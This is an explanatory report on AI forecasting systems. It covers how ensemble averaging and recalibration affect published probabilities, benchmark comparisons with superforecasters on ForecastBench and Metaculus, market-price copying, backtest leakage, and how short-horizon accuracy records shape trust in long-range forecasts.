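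| After recalibration with a = √3 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The two results fall on either side of the official's 6% threshold, so the choice of average would determine whether the forecast exceeds it. Murphy found almost no difference in accuracy between the two averages. He also tried multiplying the average log odds by a number below 1, which pulls a forecast toward 50% when the runs disagree. With a multiplier of 0.8 and no further recalibration, the same five runs would give 21%.

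Evidence on recalibration is mixed. It helped Alur and colleagues' system, made little difference to Murphy's full system and slightly reduced accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' test, possibly because the systems used different models. Correcting for excessive caution makes forecasts worse when a model is no longer too cautious. Developers can check whether a correction helps on questions that resolve soon, but they have few outcomes to use in fitting one for forecasts about 2040.

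In the example, a reader who sees only "7%" can't tell that the five runs ranged from 8% to 32%, or that recalibration lowered the estimate by 11 points. The published figure is lower than any of the runs, but it may still be the best estimate, because recalibration can sometimes remove a bias that all the runs share, while averaging can't. But the reader can't judge whether such a large adjustment suited this question.

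She also can't see the reasons behind an unusual run. In the Gulf of America case, one run found the crucial fact and forecast 28%, but the average across runs was 57%. A supervisor might have noticed the fact and checked it, whereas a plain average gives that run the same weight as the others.

More runs would make the average steadier but not necessarily more accurate. The five invented runs have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so their average would vary by about 4 points if the developer repeated the set of five. With a hundred runs, the average would vary by about 1 point. The official could get almost the same answer every day even if every run left out the same vaccine trial.

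### Three similar answers about colds

Astral Codex Ten also asked a human superforecaster the colds question. She gave a probability of 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. The two AI forecasters' estimates, 7% and 8.8%, fall within that range. This is mildly reassuring, because a faulty search or a mistake over units in just one of the forecasts would probably have made it stand out.

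The agreement doesn't show that any of the three is right, because forecasts that share sources or assumptions can agree and all be wrong. All three may have been based on the assumption that common diseases rarely become half as common in fourteen years.

Using different language models does not guarantee independent errors. Murphy added forecasts from two weaker models to those from his main model, and each addition reduced accuracy on ForecastBench. He attributes this partly to the weaker models and partly to the close correlation between the forecasts, since all three models had the same prompts, tools and search results. The two commercial systems may have less in common, but their developers have not shown that the systems' errors are independent.

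How close two forecasts look also depends on whether they are compared by difference or by ratio. Astral Codex Ten asked the same two systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with a technical method of verification, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. The gap of 1.2 percentage points is smaller than the 1.8 points between their forecasts for colds, but the second probability is more than twice the first.

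Knowing the outcome in 2040 would hardly help to choose between forecasts of 7% and 8.8%. If colds have halved by then, the 8.8% forecast gave that outcome only 1.26 times the probability that the 7% forecast did. If they haven't, the 7% forecast gave that outcome only 1.02 times the probability that the 8.8% forecast did.

### How many outcomes would settle it

To verify a forecast of 7%, researchers need many other events to which the system gave 7%. Suppose they want to know whether such events happen 7% of the time or 9%. They accept a 5% risk of rejecting 7% if it is correct and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true rate is 9%.

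A single outcome, counted as 1 or 0, has a standard deviation of √(p × (1 − p)), where p is its probability. The standard formula for the number of independent outcomes multiplies these deviations by 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection:

n = [1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93) + 0.84 × √(0.09 × 0.91)]² / (0.09 − 0.07)²

The part in square brackets is about 0.741. Its square is 0.549, and dividing by 0.0004 gives roughly 1,370 forecasts. With that many, researchers would expect about 96 events at a rate of 7% and 123 at a rate of 9%. The number needed rises steeply as the gap narrows:

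| True rates to tell apart | Independent resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 7% and 14% | about 130 |
| 7% and 9% | about 1,370 |
| 7% and 8.8% | about 1,680 |
| 7% and 6% | about 4,900 |

The last row matters most to the official, whose programme breaks even at 6%. Only forecasts close to 7% count toward these totals. ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks. If a system gave about 7% to one in twenty of them, collecting 1,370 such forecasts would take more than two years, even if every question resolved quickly.

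Many of those outcomes would also be related, because one election or market crash can decide several questions. If questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in a group, researchers would need almost twice as many questions as if the outcomes were independent. They could save time by fitting one curve to all forecasts from 1% to 99%, but this assumes that the system's errors change smoothly with the probability, so that its forecasts of 30% are evidence about its forecasts of 7%.

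Even a perfect result would describe the whole set and not the colds forecast. If half of the events had a true chance of 2% and the other half 12%, they would happen 7% of the time overall, and the system would pass the test even though every forecast was 5 points off.

### When two points matter

Small errors barely affect a Brier score. If an event's true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is:

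q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

Part of the expected Brier score comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and an error of d in the probability adds d² to it. An error of two percentage points therefore adds 0.02², or 0.0004, which is about a tenth of the improvement Alur and colleagues got by averaging ten runs. This is so small that a company trying to move up a leaderboard has little reason to worry about such errors.

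A decision can depend on small differences in probability. Suppose a dam's owner learns that it has a 1% chance of failing and that a failure would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million. If the chance is 2.2%, the expected loss is $22 million, and a $15 million repair that removes the danger becomes worth buying. Mistaking 2.2% for 1% adds only 0.00014 to the expected Brier score, the same as mistaking 51.2% for 50%.

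Murphy also reports a logarithmic score, which penalises the error at the dam about 19 times as heavily as the error near 50% and is a better guide for people who have to act on small probabilities. When a forecast is far from the decision threshold, two points do not change the decision.

### What rounding throws away

Nobody can verify the difference between 7% and 9% in one case, but rounding both to 10%, or calling both "very unlikely", can make forecasts less accurate across many cases. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and replaced the numbers with coarser values that matched common verbal categories, including the seven that US intelligence analysts use. Accuracy consistently fell, and it fell more for superforecasters than for others. The result did not depend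 on extreme probabilities or very short horizons, although the tournament's questions generally resolved within about a year.

That is good evidence against replacing a skilled forecaster's numbers with a few words, but much weaker evidence that single percentage points matter. The intelligence analysts' category "very unlikely" runs from 5% to 20%, so 7% and 8.8% both fall inside it. The forecasters were also people, and an AI forecaster's digits might carry more or less information than theirs. Developers could find out by rounding their systems' resolved forecasts and comparing the scores before and after.

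Rounding can reduce accuracy even when the individual forecasts are poor. In the set where half of the events have a 2% chance and half have a 12% chance, a forecast of 7% for every event is wrong each time but matches the average chance. Rounding it to 10% would therefore add 0.0009 to the average Brier score.

Reporting probabilities in finer detail brings quickly diminishing benefits. If a forecaster is well calibrated and spreads its forecasts evenly, rounding to the nearest 10 points worsens its Brier score by about 0.0008. Rounding to the nearest 5 points worsens it by 0.0002, and rounding to the nearest whole point by less than 0.00001. The decimal in 8.8% therefore barely improves the Brier score, even for an excellent forecaster.

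The official should still use 7% in her calculation. Rounding it to 10% would raise the programme's expected gain from $10 million to $40 million just for the sake of a round number. But she should ask the developer whether another way of averaging or recalibrating the runs would have put the estimate below 6%.

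## How far ahead has the accuracy of AI forecasters been tested?

Published comparisons between AI forecasters and the best human forecasters cover horizons of a few weeks to a few months. Over those periods, the strongest systems of 2026 were about as accurate as superforecasters. Nobody knows how accurate they are over five or ten years, because good systems are too new for such forecasts to have resolved. The little evidence on long horizons comes almost entirely from human forecasters.

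### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench asks about events that haven't happened yet, so, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in republishing the results, no model can have learned the answers in training. Half of the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. An example is whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than it is today. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where the price of a bet on an event serves as its probability. An example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

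In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the British startup Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model produce the final figure. Its p-value against the superforecasters was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. This result is consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest advantage for either side.

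Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time the Institute had seen this. The Institute considers these questions especially important because they often call for judgement about one-off events. A computer has an advantage on dataset questions because it can look up how often a series has risen in the past.

The test covered only a short period. The leaderboard lists the system as Cassi-2026-05-10, and it first passed the superforecasters there on 29 June, 50 days after 10 May. New entries appear only after 50 days, so the system almost certainly made its first forecasts on 10 May. Those forecasts were 67 days old when the Institute announced parity on 16 July, so none of the outcomes behind the claim can have had a longer horizon than that.

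ForecastBench includes longer-range forecasts, since a dataset question can require up to eight forecasts for different dates. But in spring 2026, Good Judgment noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly dataset questions and those with the shortest horizons.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus compares AI forecasters with people who answer the same questions at about the same time. Wilson (2026) reported the spring 2026 results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Metaculus picked ten professionals for their records on the platform and compared their answers to 99 questions with those of the ten bots that had scored best on a separate set of questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half without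 seeing the professionals' answers.

Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, then compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The bots averaged −1.25 points a question in the spring, so the professionals were slightly ahead. The bots would get this score by giving an outcome a 49.4% chance when the professionals gave it 50%. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.247), and the 95% confidence interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, is narrow enough to make a large advantage for either side unlikely on questions of this kind. A year earlier the bots had averaged −20.03, which is like giving 41% when the professionals gave 50%.

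Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported an even smaller gap the next season, with the professionals leading by 0.26 points a question, far too little to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935).

These near ties were between a team of bots and a team of professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and in summer four of them did. Averaging may have helped the bots more because the professionals could already see one another's forecasts and correct their own. An official who buys one system probably gets less accuracy than the ten-bot team achieved. Averaging every available bot would not do better, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals.

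The spring questions opened between 7 January and 15 April and all resolved by the end of May, so every forecast looked less than five months ahead. One question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The result persuaded fewer people than it might have because the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

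A high place in the Cup also depends on continual updating, because points go to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest. This favours bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus synthesis of its own analyses and other research, reports that one of the platform's simpler bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup. It also ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

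| Result | Human comparison | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system on ForecastBench, July 2026 | Median of 39 superforecasters, collected in July 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| Team of ten bots on Metaculus, spring 2026 | Team of ten professionals | Under 5 months |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Hundreds of entrants | About 4 months |

The next contest will test forecasts made somewhat further ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) invites AI agents to compete with people on questions that resolve by the end of 2027. The contest opens early that year, so some forecasts could be made almost twelve months ahead.

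### Is the human baseline too old?

Eight days after the parity announcement, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares machines that keep improving with people who forecast once, in July 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment cites experimental evidence that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. It sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

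The Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions, and it warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The human sample is also small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data, counts only 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters beat the market price on those questions, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354 on the Brier scale. An imprecise human score makes it easier for a machine's score to be statistically indistinguishable from it.

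The baseline may also favor the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark compares a single language model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. This complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Metaculus provides the best reply to Good Judgment, because its professionals are tested again each season and can discuss their forecasts. In July, Good Judgment pointed out that the Metaculus professionals had won every comparison by a large margin. Less than six weeks later, Metaculus published the spring result, in which that margin had almost disappeared.

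The Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. When they do, the comparison will at first cover only the questions that resolve soonest.

Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. It argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are dataset questions, because forecasters can largely answer them from sports records and statistics. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which data are sparse. It says that language models have not equalled its superforecasters on client work, though it admits that the sample is small. Metaculus partly meets the objection about question choice, because its staff write questions on subjects from elections to epidemics. But questions that have to resolve by May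 can't cover most of the risks that governments worry about.

People on both sides have changed their minds as results came in. The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they had come close. By then he was working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

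### Do the systems copy the market?

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters usually see a recent price from the market that supplied the question, so a system could score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment noted that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and complained that nobody had checked whether the same was true of the newest systems.

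Dominus worked out what score a pure copier would get. ForecastBench takes a forecaster's Brier score on each market question and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. A forecaster who submitted exactly that price would therefore have an adjusted score of zero. To turn adjusted scores into a scale on which 100 is perfect, the benchmark adds back a constant C, the average Brier score of the market price, and calculates:

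published score = (1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100

In August 2026 C was 0.076935. Its square root is 0.2774, so a forecaster who copied the due-date price would score 72.26. But forecasters saw a price that was ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score 0.007594 higher on 3,175 questions that had both prices. Adding this difference to C gives 0.084529, which has a square root of 0.2907, so copying the displayed price would score 70.93. This calculation assumes that the copier would face a typical mix of the benchmark's questions.

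| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own simple bots, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same bots with the price | 68.1 |
| Copier of the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the due-date price, so they would have done better by copying it. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly more accurate without the correction, and Dominus thinks it fair to judge them that way because others had singled them out beforehand.

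*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a self-published preprint, reached a similar conclusion. Across 25 rounds, the leading language models added almost nothing to the information in a busy market's price, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round with human data. The preprint appeared in June 2026, shortly before Cassi's system took the lead.

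So copying the market price can't fully explain that system's score, but the price may still have helped. The superforecasters had the price too, and some mentioned it in their explanations. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it shows only how well each improves on a market's estimate. Half of the market questions also had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, so much of the test concerned events whose outcomes traders already considered almost certain.

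Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. An AI forecaster did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The official who wants to know about colds in 2040 has no market price to give the system, so results on questions without a price would be more informative for her. The simple bots' drop from 68.1 to 51.5 shows how much a price can matter, though it probably overstates the loss for a system like Cassi's, which can search for other evidence.

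Comparing scores from different dates also requires care. The superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. Later questions were harder for the market, which raised C by more than a third and lowered every score on the scale.

### Who sells forecasts, and for what

Several companies already sell AI forecasts. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an American startup, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds have been the quickest to buy. Mantic, a British company, has worked for the British government, and FutureSearch's cofounder suggests that customers could use forecasts to decide which medical treatments to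 fund. A hedge fund that bets on next month's oil price can soon see whether the forecasts make money, but someone who funds medical research may have to wait a decade to learn whether a forecast was right.

Customers can ask AI forecasters about the distant future. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a demonstration in which he and a Metaculus employee used the platform's new Autocast tool to ask whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool answers such a question in the same form as it answers one about next month.

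The official also needs conditional forecasts, which the main tests leave out. She wants to know how likely colds are to halve if she funds the programme, and how likely if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected newer systems to have improved but wouldn't guess by how much. Cassi is more confident and told Astral Codex Ten (*Open Thread 461*) that it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions.

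### What people's forecasts show beyond a year

Human forecasters become less accurate as the horizon grows, but good ones start out more accurate. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues measured how well people could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This doesn't show that the same five-to-one ratio holds over longer horizons, with superforecasters predicting ten years ahead as well as others predict two.

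In a rare test at longer range, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published a 2023 study of human forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. The forecasters estimated how likely countries were to acquire nuclear weapons and national borders were to change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy fell faster. Both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast over decades than most. Astral Codex Ten calls the study the lone bright spot in research on long-term forecasting but notes that AI forecasters might do better or worse than the humans it tested.

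The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to link near-term and long-term forecasts directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity. Some questions would resolve within a few years, while others ran to 2100. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, so the longest of these horizons was about three years.

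Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

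The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved near-term questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so participants' near-term accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one long-term estimate over another.

That result doesn't show that accurate near-term forecasters are bad at judging distant risks, since nobody knows the outcomes for 2100. Scores on 38 questions also depend a good deal on luck, which would weaken any real correlation. When the next group of questions resolves in 2030, researchers will be able to check whether the people who were accurate over three years remained so over eight.

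### Using the past as a substitute

Researchers can test forecasts without waiting by backtesting, which means having a model forecast events that have already happened while trying to hide everything that came after the forecast date. In the ideal version, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the dream experiment, the model's training data would contain nothing about modern events. A model trained only on text written before 1970, for example, could forecast the next decade, and researchers could score its forecasts the same day.

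Researchers could use such a model to test long-range forecasts directly, but it would be a poor substitute for a system on sale in 2026. Far less digitised text is available from before 1970, so the model would probably reason less well. If its training data included a modern introduction to an old book, it could learn how events turned out. Researchers could ask it thousands of questions, but the answers would all come from one period of history, in which a single oil crisis or war decided many outcomes at once.

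Ordinary backtests of modern models rely on a training cutoff, the date after which a model has seen no text. Asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites research that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know about past events. A strict test therefore has to start after the cutoff, which keeps the forecasting horizon short. The models on FutureSearch's backtesting leaderboard had cutoffs between June 2025 and May 2026. By December 2026, a strict test could cover at most 18 months for the model with the earliest cutoff and seven months for the model with the latest.

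Search tools can also give AI forecasters information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues claimed in 2025 that their system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. They had tested it on two rounds that had already resolved, and they found that 1.65% of its search results contained such information. The share of affected questions could be much larger, about 28% if a system read 20 results for each question and leaks were spread at random. Many leaks may have been harmless, but the others could account for a lead as small as 0.003.

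The synthesis also describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Its advantage came entirely from recalibration, which its developers didn't apply to the crowd's forecasts; before that step it had scored 0.0999. In an informal check, its success did not carry over to another set of questions. Metaculus concluded that backtests had not yet shown any bot to be as good as a superforecaster. The live results from later in 2026 make that conclusion look out of date for short horizons, but the doubts about backtests remain.

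Some leaks are too subtle to remove. FutureSearch found no sign that the outcomes of its test questions had leaked to Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models of mid-2026. But it warned that the model's training had ended close to the dates of those questions, which gave it better information about the news of the time than older models had and let it search more effectively. A model forecasting events in 2040 does not have this advantage.

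Daily Oracle, a benchmark built from news stories, gives a rough idea of how much recent information matters. The synthesis reports that models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Access to newer articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. The decline measures the effect of outdated knowledge, though some of it may come from models remembering older events. It is still relevant to long-range forecasting, because anyone forecasting four years ahead also lacks the news from those years.

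### Forecasts of AI progress

AI itself is the subject on which skilled forecasters have most clearly erred in one direction. In the tournament of 2022, participants predicted how well language models would do on three tests and when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

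| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A single miss like this would be weak evidence against the superforecasters, and the same improvements in language models drove all four outcomes. If the outcomes had been unrelated and the superforecasters' probabilities right, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000. With the same probabilities, the chance could have been as high as 2.3% if the outcomes were so closely linked that one could hardly happen without the others. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts defend the forecasters on these grounds, counting the years from 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated mistake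 and expecting better results later.

AI forecasters seem to share the bias. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, within the year. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that the AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

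Astral Codex Ten suggests that the usual method may be at fault. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present, which works when the world changes slowly but fails when a quantity grows faster than its history suggests. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress does not fix this. Researchers at the Institute said the forecaster then raises its estimates for every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

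Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that a few forecasters predicted AI's technical progress well by taking steady trends seriously, even when the resulting predictions sounded like science fiction. The same people did much worse on politics and culture.

The 2022 participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Raising every forecast to correct for the errors about AI would have made the climate forecasts worse.

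### Why a correction for short questions may fail on long ones

Recalibration has the same problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises a Metaculus analysis in which recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on near-term yes-or-no questions. But developers fit the formula to correct errors in resolved forecasts, and long-range forecasts may have different errors.

Suppose that a system is too cautious about events that resolve within three months, so that those it gives a 20% chance happen only 8% of the time. The formula that Alur and colleagues use would correctly change 20% to 8%. Now suppose that over ten years, events given 20% happen 25% of the time. Applying the same formula would turn a forecast that is 5 points too low into one that is 17 points too low, making its avoidable contribution to the Brier score more than eleven times as large.

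Whether yes or no is the more common answer can also depend on how far ahead a question looks. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no, perhaps partly because little happens in a few weeks. An event with a 1% chance of happening in any month has about a 3% chance of happening within three months, but an 82% chance within fourteen years. If a system gives 6% to such events over three months, a developer may correct it by halving the odds. The same correction would lower an accurate fourteen-year forecast from 82% to 69%.

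The error could go the other way for colds. A system may overestimate what a new vaccine can achieve in fourteen years, as the 2022 participants overestimated carbon capture. In that case, a formula that lowered its forecast would improve it. Nobody can tell from three-month questions which case applies.

Developers could learn from fitting a formula to forecasts that resolved within a month and testing it on forecasts that took a year to resolve. No published study appears to have done this for AI forecasters. ForecastBench has collected forecasts since 2024, so its archive could probably support a test with horizons of up to about two years, though only for models from that time, which are weaker than current ones.

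## What happens when trust earned on short-term questions is carried to long-term ones?

People probably carry some of their trust in a machine from short-term questions over to long-term ones, and nobody knows whether this makes their long-term estimates better or worse. That depends on how fast the machine loses accuracy as the horizon grows, compared with the person it advises. If an official's own judgement about 2040 is as poor as the machine's, trusting the machine too much may not make her estimate much worse.

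The worry is that people who hear that an AI forecaster does well on questions that resolve within a few months will trust it more. They may then extend that trust to questions about the distant future, on which nobody has tested it. Errors on those questions won't show for years, so experience can't reduce the trust in the meantime. People can't see the difference in the estimate either, because 7% looks the same whether the outcome is due next month or in 2040. Experiments support parts of this argument, some more strongly than others, but no published experiment appears to have tested all of it.

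### How much a good record raises trust

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether people follow a model more often when they hear that it is accurate. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 online participants read about pairs of people who had met at speed-dating events. For each pair, participants predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some participants learned that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others learned nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same forty cases with the same model predictions.

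Participants told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those given a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. After twenty cases, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Over the remaining twenty cases, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation.

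An official with a forecast about 2040 remains in the position those participants were in before they saw the screen. She has heard about the system's record but has no results of her own to compare with it, so the record may keep its stronger effect for years.

Seeing the results also raised trust in every group, including people who had expected 90% or 95% accuracy and saw only 80%. Yin and colleagues' data suggest that people compared the model with themselves more than with its advertised accuracy, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched the model. But in the second experiment, some participants heard that a model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%. Those who had scored below 55% themselves did not start trusting it more.

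People adjust how much they rely on a machine when they see evidence of its accuracy. In the third experiment, 1,042 participants saw a model score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half, then received identical predictions in the second. Those who had seen it score higher followed it more often. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, likewise found that people relied on a decision aid selectively when they could compare its accuracy with their own. The official can't make that comparison for events in 2040, because both accuracies are unknown.

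Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, measured how a stated accuracy record affects the weight people give to advice. They asked 410 people to imagine owning a house and estimate its value, then showed them an estimate from either an online algorithm or a human estate agent. They also told some participants that 90% of the adviser's estimates fell within $5,000 of the sale price. Participants needed the value either to decide whether to sell or to report it on a loan application.

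| Purpose and adviser | Weight of advice, no accuracy rate | Weight of advice, 90% accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell, algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Reporting to a lender, algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Reporting to a lender, human agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The record raised reliance on the algorithm when people were deciding for themselves, but not when they had to report to someone else. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of estimates that miss. A simpler explanation also fits the table. People reporting to a lender may already have relied heavily on the algorithm because it seemed objective. A further experiment partly supports this, as people whose goal was to be objective favoured the algorithm more than people whose goal was to be accurate. An official who has to defend her spending to a minister might rely on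 an AI forecaster before hearing anything about its record.

In a pilot study, participants relied no more on advice with a 99% accuracy rate than on advice with a 90% rate, although the higher rate implies a tenth as many misses. People may therefore treat a good record as a general sign of reliability, without adjusting their reliance to how good it is. The evidence is fairly thin, because this is a working paper and the difference between the two purposes was only marginally significant for the algorithm (one-sided p = 0.06). The advice was also always 6% below the participant's own estimate, so the study can't show how much people should have relied on it.

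### From one kind of question to another

A short-term record affects the official's use of the 7% only if she thinks it applies to a question about 2040. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make such inferences. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to arithmetic.

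For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a machine's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gave people no reason to expect correct arithmetic. The researchers had to search for pairs that people considered related, such as a question about chemistry and one about metabolism. This is evidence against the idea that success on one subject makes people trust a machine on everything.

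Forecasts with different horizons may be an exception, because they can look almost identical. "Will the rate of colds halve by next March?" and "Will the rate of colds halve by 2040?" differ only in the date. People might treat that as a small change, although it affects accuracy far more than a change of subject might. Vafa and colleagues did not test questions about the future, so their data don't show whether people make this mistake.

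Mistakes did affect participants' beliefs more than successes. A statistical model of their judgements put the chance of a changed belief at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The researchers then used this statistical model to check how well people's beliefs would match the actual performance of eight language models. If right and wrong answers mattered equally, the match was best for GPT-4, the strongest of the eight. If a wrong answer was so harmful that people should use a language model only when 99% sure it would be right, the match was worst for GPT-4. The gap was small (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best match 0.392, on a scale from 0 to 1), and all eight models are now old. But the likely reason still applies. A strong model succeeds on hard questions, which makes people too confident about similar questions that it gets wrong.

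*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises later experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which found that people judge what a language model can do by what people find difficult. This habit could help or harm when they judge long-range forecasts. Most people know that they can't see far ahead, and may rightly expect a machine to struggle too. But an AI forecaster's record includes estimates that almost nobody could match unaided, such as a carmaker's quarterly deliveries. A question about whether colds will still be common in 2040 may look easy by comparison.

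People also tend to expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it.

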